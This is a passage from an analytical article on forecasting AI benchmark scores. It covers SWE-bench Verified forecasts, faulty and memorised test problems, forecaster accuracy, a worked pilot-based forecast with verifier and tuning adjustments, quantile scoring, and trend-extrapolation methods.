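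Respondents forecasting SWE-bench Verified scores expected reasoning models to be especially good at coding and noted that companies were working hard to raise this score. They also argued that scores climb quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve. Many started from o3's 71.7%, but the survey's rules excluded that score because they allowed only one attempt per problem, and Binksmith and colleagues classed o3's result as the best of five. The best eligible score was still 70% in May 2025, so forecasters who extended the trend from 71.7% assumed several months of progress that hadn't yet happened under the rules.

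*AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, also overshot. It predicted 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. The four Metaculus users who answered the survey's questions in February 2025 did better, predicting 77.3% for the end of the year, but they are too few to show that their method was better.

### Did faulty problems hold the score near 80%?

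Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems explained why the score on SWE-bench Verified stopped short of 88%. Earlier analyses had estimated that 5–10% of the benchmark's 500 problems were faulty, and 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model in Epoch's runs.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines the 138 problems that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and the review found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). The most common flaw was a test that required details the task never mentioned. In one case, the tests required a function with a particular name, so a correct repair that used another name failed. Other tests checked for features that the task hadn't requested.

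Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, below the median forecast of 88%. The best system of 2025, which scored 80.9%, would have failed only 13 or 14 of the other problems.

But models can pass some of the flawed problems. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. Epoch's 87% leaves at most 65 problems that no model had solved, so some model must have solved at least 17 of the 82. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 93.9%, according to the reference page *SWE-bench*. That leaves about 30 failures, so Mythos Preview must have passed more than 50 of the flawed problems.

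A model can pass a flawed test by guessing the unstated detail or by recalling the original fix. The fixes are public, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce some of them, or the text of the tasks, from memory. On one task, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned the later software release that introduced a setting the tests required. The ceiling may therefore be near 84% for a model that was not trained on the fixes and well above 90% for one that was.

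The audit doesn't show how many points memory adds to any model's score. The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited problems that o3 often failed, and faulty problems are probably common among those. The other 362 problems may also have faults, including tests that accept wrong repairs.

Epoch was right that faulty problems didn't impose a fixed limit near 80%, but they were more common than it had assumed. To score 88%, a system would have had to pass at least 22 of the faulty problems, which was a good reason to forecast a lower score for 2025. The test settings may also have mattered. Scores improved significantly when Epoch upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

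### Better forecasters or easier questions?

Hypermind's forecasters missed the 2022 MATH score by 1.94 in log-odds, and the largest miss in the 2025 survey was 1.03. Forecasters may have learned from earlier mistakes, but the survey also asked about only one year, attracted people who follow AI closely, and mostly covered benchmarks whose scores were already rising.

FrontierMath offers a rough test, because different respondents answered the same question before and after a jump in the score. When the record was 2%, the median forecast was about 1.7 too low in log-odds, nearly as bad as Hypermind's forecast for MATH. After o3's score of 24% became public, the median was about 0.4 too high. The two groups answered only a few weeks apart and are unlikely to have differed that much in skill. Hypermind's forecasters also did far better on MATH after Minerva raised the record.

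The expert panel's forecasts show that a short horizon doesn't guarantee accuracy. In late 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, exceeding the 2026 forecast and matching the 2030 one.

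That score was five problems out of 15, so each problem was worth almost seven points. The leading models had previously solved just one each, but according to a note under the Institute's article, they had solved three different problems between them. Their combined coverage was therefore already 20%, above the median forecast for a year later. Looking at coverage across models as well as the record would have given forecasters a reason to forecast a higher score.

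The panel's next testable forecast also looks low, even though it covered only eight months. In April and May 2026, panelists predicted what the best model's time horizon on METR's software tasks, at 80% reliability, would be at the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The question remains open until the end of 2026, but this result already exceeds the public's median and is close to the other two.

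Half of the respondents to the AI Digest survey thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. They were no more accurate on the benchmarks than the respondents who expected this later, which is some evidence against the idea that the survey did well because its respondents expected fast progress. The respondents predicted AI company revenue much less accurately than benchmarks. Their median forecast for the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% ranges contained it.

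The easier questions probably explain more of the improvement than better forecasting does. A proper test would ask the same people, at the same time, about benchmarks with scores near zero and benchmarks that models have half solved.

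## Building a forecast for a given budget

Most forecasters in these contests worked from published records. Someone who can run the model, even on a few dozen problems, has more to go on, because a small trial shows how often the model succeeds and which problems it almost never solves. A forecast for a stated budget can then follow these steps:

1. Fix the question, including the split, the budget, the number of submissions, the date, and the answer if nobody makes an attempt.
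2. Run a pilot on problems with known answers to measure pass@1, coverage and the verifier's error rates.
3. Find comparable past cases and convert their gains to log-odds.
4. Estimate what each planned improvement would add.
5. Remove the overlap by applying the improvements in order, with tuning before sampling and selection.
6. Apply the ceiling that faulty problems impose.
7. Estimate the chance that nobody does the work by the date.
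8. Write down a distribution that includes that chance.

Steinhardt's 2022 forecast for MATH covered most of these steps without a pilot, using the figures Google had published for Minerva.

### Running the pilot

The problems that matter most to a coverage forecast are the ones the model solves rarely. Kazdan and colleagues derive how to divide a large number of samples if the forecaster already knew each problem's success chance p. For a forecast at k samples per problem, each problem should get samples in proportion to

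√( p × (1 − p)^(2k−1) )

This is largest at p = 1/(2k). A forecast at 100 samples should therefore give the most attention to problems with a one-in-200 chance and almost none to problems with an even chance.

Nobody knows p beforehand, but a short first round of sampling can identify the easy problems. Suppose a set of 50 problems has the same proportions as the invented benchmark, with 25 that the model solves half the time, 15 that it solves 1% of the time, and 10 that it can't solve. If 1,600 samples are spread evenly, each problem gets 32, and the model solves about four of the 1% problems at least once. If each problem instead gets eight samples and the rest go to those still unsolved, the hard problems get nearly 60 each in total, and the model solves six or seven of the 1% problems.

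The forecaster should fit a distribution of success probabilities rather than a line through the first few coverage figures, because in tests the line often predicted coverage above 100%.

### Past gains in log-odds

The table lists eight measured changes. The harness result comes from *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, in which Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared their own simple harness with the best public one known to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

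| Change | Before | After | Gain (log-odds) | Type of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva on MATH, mathematical training | 8.8% | 33.6% | +1.66 | Selected (one sample) |
| Minerva on MATH, vote among 64 samples | 33.6% | 50.3% | +0.69 | Selected |
| o3 preview on ARC-AGI-1, 6 to 1,024 samples | 75.7% | 87.5% | +0.81 | Selected (two answers) |
| GoogLeNet on ImageNet, averaging 1,008 predictions | 89.9% | 93.3% | +0.45 | Selected (top five) |
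| DeepSeek-Coder on SWE-bench Lite, 1 to 250 samples | 15.9% | 56% | +1.91 | Coverage |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, better harness | 33% | 62.2% | +1.21 | Selected |
| Llama-3-8B on MATH, 100 to 10,000 samples | 40.5% | 41.4% | +0.04 | Selected |
| Verifier filtering single attempts on SWE-bench Verified | 32.5% | 25.1% | −0.36 | Selected |

The last column matters when borrowing a gain from another result, because the gain per doubling varies. Coverage on SWE-bench Lite rose by 0.24 logits per doubling of samples, while Minerva's voting and o3's larger budget each added about 0.11 logits per doubling.

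Most of these cases are well known because they succeeded. GoogLeNet won its contest, OpenAI announced o3's score at a public event, and the best public harness is by definition the one that beat the others. The two poor results come from papers that were studying the limits of sampling and checking. The average gain of the first six rows is 1.12, and including the last two lowers it to 0.80. The changes are too different for the average to mean much, but the drop shows how much a few missing failures can matter. Teams seldom publish a tuning run that achieved nothing, so many more failures probably went unreported.

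### Wider samples of benchmarks

A larger collection of benchmarks reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Steinhardt drew on a 2021 chart from the Dynabench project when he assumed that progress on MATH would slow. The chart put several datasets on a common scale from baseline to ceiling, but those datasets were benchmarks that people had kept working on.

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, looked at 3,765 benchmarks in language and vision from Papers With Code, a public archive of results. Only 51% had results from three or more dates. To study the shape of progress, the researchers needed at least five successive records over a year or more, which just 654 benchmarks had. These supplied 1,079 curves, since some benchmarks use several measures:

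| Shape of the record over time | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early gains, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a late burst | 241 | 22% |

More than a fifth of the curves had a late burst, so a flat record is weak evidence that a score will stay flat. The true proportion could be higher, because a curve is counted only after its burst has happened. There is also a risk that nobody will work on a given benchmark. 49% of benchmarks had fewer than three dated results, although the archive was incomplete and may be missing some. Attention is also very uneven. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the top 22% appeared in as many papers as the rest combined.

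*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 text benchmarks and found that 29 were highly *saturated*, meaning that the leading models' scores were too close to tell apart. The share was 42.9% for benchmarks under two years old and 54.5% for those over five, but this trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the test problems private made no clear difference to saturation, though only four of the benchmarks had private problems.

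These figures do not tell a forecaster how quickly scores reach their ceiling. The index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the statistical error in their scores:

saturation = exp( −(gap / standard error)² )

A benchmark on which five models bunch together at 30% could therefore count as saturated. The index also calculates the standard error as if a benchmark had only the square root of its number of problems. It treats a 200-problem benchmark as having 14, so the benchmark would still count as highly saturated if the leading models scored around 85% and were spread over nearly eight points. And the sample leans towards popular benchmarks, as Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge, because most had to appear in at least five developer reports to be included.

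Even a representative set of past cases can mislead when the way models are built changes. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) had an AI judge compare how models solved easy problems, and used the comparisons to predict their ability on harder ones. For models from late 2025 and early 2026, the average squared error was about a fifth of what it would have been if each new model had been assumed to match the average model of the previous half-year. But judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. In mathematics and science, the method did no better than the simple assumption in four of the ten periods tested.

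### A worked forecast

In this invented example, a model has a published score of 24% on 150 held-back problems, with one sample per problem. A forecaster must predict the model's highest published score on those problems by the end of next year. An entrant may draw 100 samples per problem but must submit one answer to each, and may spend a modest sum on fine-tuning. If nobody publishes a better result, the highest score remains 24%.

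The forecaster runs a pilot on 50 public problems. The benchmark's owner has already removed the faulty ones from this set, and expects 5% of the held-back problems to be faulty. The pilot's pass@1 is 25%, and the results fit the same three kinds of problem as before, in the same proportions. The verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones.

For fine-tuning, the nearest case in the table is Minerva, whose training multiplied the odds of a right answer by 5.3. A modest budget should buy a much smaller gain, so the forecaster assumes a quarter of Minerva's gain in log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 1.5. That raises the chance of success from 50% to 60% on the easy problems and from 1% to 1.5% on the long shots.

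| Stage | Estimated score |
|---|---|
| One sample | 25% |
| 100 samples with an exact check (coverage) | 69% |
| 100 samples with the actual verifier | 63% |
| The same after tuning | 66% |
| The same with 5% of problems faulty | 63% |

Applying tuning before sampling accounts for the overlap between their gains. Tuning alone would raise pass@1 by about five points, but it raises the final score by less than four. Adding the separate gains in log-odds would have given a forecast of 68% instead of 66%.

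The ceiling lowers the estimate to 0.95 × 66%, or about 63%, because no answer to a faulty problem counts as right. This adjustment is correct only because the public problems had been cleaned. If the pilot had included faulty problems, they would already have been counted as failures, and the adjustment would have counted them twice.

### From an estimate to a distribution

The 63% is the estimate if somebody does the work. The forecaster next gives each uncertain input a low and a high value, with a one-in-ten chance of falling beyond either:

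- The verifier may accept anywhere from 0.2% to 5% of wrong answers. The pilot produced only about a dozen false acceptances, and some came from the same few problems. This puts the score between 53% and 68%.
- The 50 public problems may be easier or harder than the held-back ones, which gives 56% to 70%.
- Tuning may do nothing or multiply the odds by 2.5, which gives 59% to 67%.
- The faulty share may be 10% or 2%, which gives 60% to 65%.
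- The hard problems may include fewer but easier long shots, or more but harder ones, which gives 61% to 65%.

With only 150 problems, chance can also move the final test score five points either way. If these errors are independent, the forecaster can square their distances from 63%, add the squares and take the square root, which gives a range of 49% to 74%.

The forecaster can check the forecast against the table of past gains. If the score rose as fast as coverage did on SWE-bench Lite, 100 samples would raise it from 25% to 62%, close to the 63% estimated for the verifier before tuning. If it rose only as fast as Minerva's score did with voting, 100 samples would raise it to 42%, and tuning and faulty problems would bring that to about 46%. The forecast therefore assumes a verifier almost as useful as an exact check. Because the verifier may be less useful than that, the forecaster lowers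 the 10th percentile from 49% to 45%, and also raises the 90th from 74% to 76% because earlier forecasters' ranges were so often too narrow.

Finally, there is a 30% chance that nobody spends the money and the score stays at 24%. This takes up the lowest 30% of the distribution, so the remaining outcomes share the other 70%. The overall median is the point with another 20% of the probability below it, which is 20/70, or 29%, of the way through the funded outcomes. The overall 90th percentile is 60/70, or 86%, of the way through. With half a bell curve fitted on each side of 63%, the results are:

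| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| If somebody does the work | 45% | 63% | 76% |
| Overall | 24% | 55% | 74% |

The three overall percentiles don't show that scores between 25% and 40% are very unlikely, so it is better to publish the 30% chance and the funded range alongside them.

### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time to its low or high value. The other inputs and the width of the funded distribution stay the same.

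| Input | Values tried | Overall median | Overall 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that nobody pays | 55% or 5% | 24% to 62% | 71% to 76% |
| Wrong answers the verifier accepts | 5% or 0.2% | 45% to 60% | 63% to 79% |
| Difficulty of the public problems | Easier or harder than the rest | 48% to 62% | 67% to 80% |
| Effect of tuning on the odds | ×1 or ×2.5 | 52% to 59% | 70% to 78% |
| Faulty problems | 10% or 2% | 52% to 57% | 71% to 76% |
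| Mix of hard problems | Fewer or more long shots | 53% to 57% | 72% to 76% |

The chance that nobody pays has the largest effect on the median. It also determines the 10th percentile, which rises to 40% if that chance is only 5% and stays at 24% in every other row. Someone betting on the published score should therefore find out whether any team plans to enter. The verifier's error rate has the largest effect on the 90th percentile, so an evaluator who wants to know how capable the model could become should next check the verifier on hard problems.

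### Scoring the forecast

A *proper scoring rule* gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they really believe. For percentiles, one such rule is the quantile loss. If q is the percentile as a fraction (0.1 for the 10th), x is the forecast at that percentile and y is the outcome, both in points, then:

loss = q × (y − x) if the outcome is above the forecast

loss = (1 − q) × (x − y) if the outcome is below it

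A lower loss is better. Raising x by one point reduces the loss by q when the outcome is higher and increases it by 1 − q when the outcome is lower. The two effects cancel on average when the chance of a lower outcome is q, which is the definition of that percentile. Forecasters therefore gain nothing by reporting a number above or below their real estimate.

Suppose nobody does the work and the score stays at 24%. The 10th percentile was exactly right, so its loss is 0. The loss is 0.5 × 31 = 15.5 for the median of 55% and 0.1 × 50 = 5 for the 90th percentile of 74%, which makes the total 20.5. If somebody does the work and gets 68%, the three losses are 4.4, 6.5 and 0.6, for a total of 11.5.

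For comparison, imagine a rival who makes the same estimates but forgets that nobody might enter, and so publishes 45%, 63% and 76%:

| Outcome | Full forecast | Rival who assumes an entry |
|---|---|---|
| 24% (nobody pays) | 20.5 | 43.6 |
| 68% (somebody does) | 11.5 | 5.6 |
| Average, weighted 30% and 70% | 14.2 | 17.0 |

The rival does better in the more likely case but worse on average. It would also do better on average if the real chance of no entry were below about 20%.

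### Forecasting without a pilot

Other methods need no access to the model, and the simplest extends a trend. Pimpale and colleagues tested several versions on 38 models and six benchmarks, repeatedly using older models to predict the scores of newer ones. One version fits an S-curve directly to release dates and record scores. The most accurate version uses a straight line to predict a measure of general capability from release dates, then uses an S-curve to convert that measure into a benchmark score.

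Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, had introduced that measure. They found that three numbers per model explained about 97% of the variation in 77 models' scores on a set of standard benchmarks, and that the first alone explained nearly 80%. They then predicted a harder benchmark with

log-odds(score) ≈ α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃

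where S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's three capability numbers and the other symbols are fitted constants. They report that fits to weaker models accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks, and that the method could also predict how much step-by-step reasoning and majority voting would help stronger models. A forecaster could use such a fit to adjust a past gain for a better model, instead of assuming that the gain in log-odds stays constant.

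In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) applied a similar idea to 84 recent models and 133 benchmarks. Fewer than a quarter of the possible scores were public, and their program filled in the rest from two numbers per model. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) gave language models only a written description of a test, with its name and results removed, and asked them to predict the score of GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

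| Information used | Error (points) | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Release date (Pimpale and colleagues) | 12.5 | Root mean square, record scores only |
| Release date, through general capability (Pimpale and colleagues) | 8.2 | Root mean square, record scores only |
| One known score for a new model (Zeng and Papailiopoulos) | 9.2 | Median |
| Five known scores for a new model (Zeng and Papailiopoulos) | 4.8 | Median |
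| Description of the test, read by GPT-5 (Park and colleagues) | 14.8 | Mean |

The table can't be used to rank the methods precisely, because it mixes root mean square errors, which give extra weight to large misses, with median errors, which don't depend on how large those misses are. The methods also predicted scores on different benchmarks.

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues extrapolated trends to forecast that by January 2026 the best systems would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench. The results were 80.9% and 82%, so their forecast was too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench. The AI Digest survey missed in the same directions, by slightly more on both benchmarks.

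Extrapolating from training compute works only over a limited range. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tried to predict a model's pass rate from those of models trained with less compute. The forecasts were useful when the smaller models had at least about a hundredth of the target model's training compute, but became unreliable below that. The shape of the curve may matter less than how far it is extrapolated. On GPQA Diamond, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fitted an S-shaped upper boundary to the scores that models had reached at each level of compute, and a more flexible curve looked much the same.

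Known scores on other benchmarks are more informative, but they reduce the error less than the published figures suggest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report a median error of 2.6 points when they reveal ten of a new model's scores, but they count those ten as predictions with zero error. For a model with 25 public scores, the median of all 25 errors would then be the third-smallest error among the 15 actual predictions. Their test of GPT-5.5 as a forecaster also shows how memory can help. Its median error was 3.5 points with the names of the models and benchmarks. Without the names it was 4.7, about the same as their own program's.

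These methods can also produce a range for each predicted score. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) predicted the scores of models left out of its fit, most of them larger relatives of models in the fit, and nearly all its ranges contained the true score. The ranges were widest on GPQA and MuSR (a test of multi-step reasoning), where scores did not rise steadily with model size.

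Descriptions are the weakest evidence, but GPT-5's predictions from them were still better than guessing the average score every time, which would have given an error of 23 points on the 2025 tests. Seven doctoral students who made 140 predictions of the same kind had an average error of 19.6 points, against 21.7 for guessing the average. GPT-5 was better at predicting which of two parts of a test would be harder, which could help someone decide what to include in a pilot.

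None of these methods takes the number of samples or the quality of the verifier as an ordinary input. Pimpale and colleagues warn that their forecasts leave out extra inference compute, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos use one standard setting per model. The methods are best suited to estimating the starting score of a model that doesn't exist yet or that the forecaster can't run. The forecaster then has to add the gains from a larger budget separately, with a wider range because the model's chances of solving individual problems are unknown.
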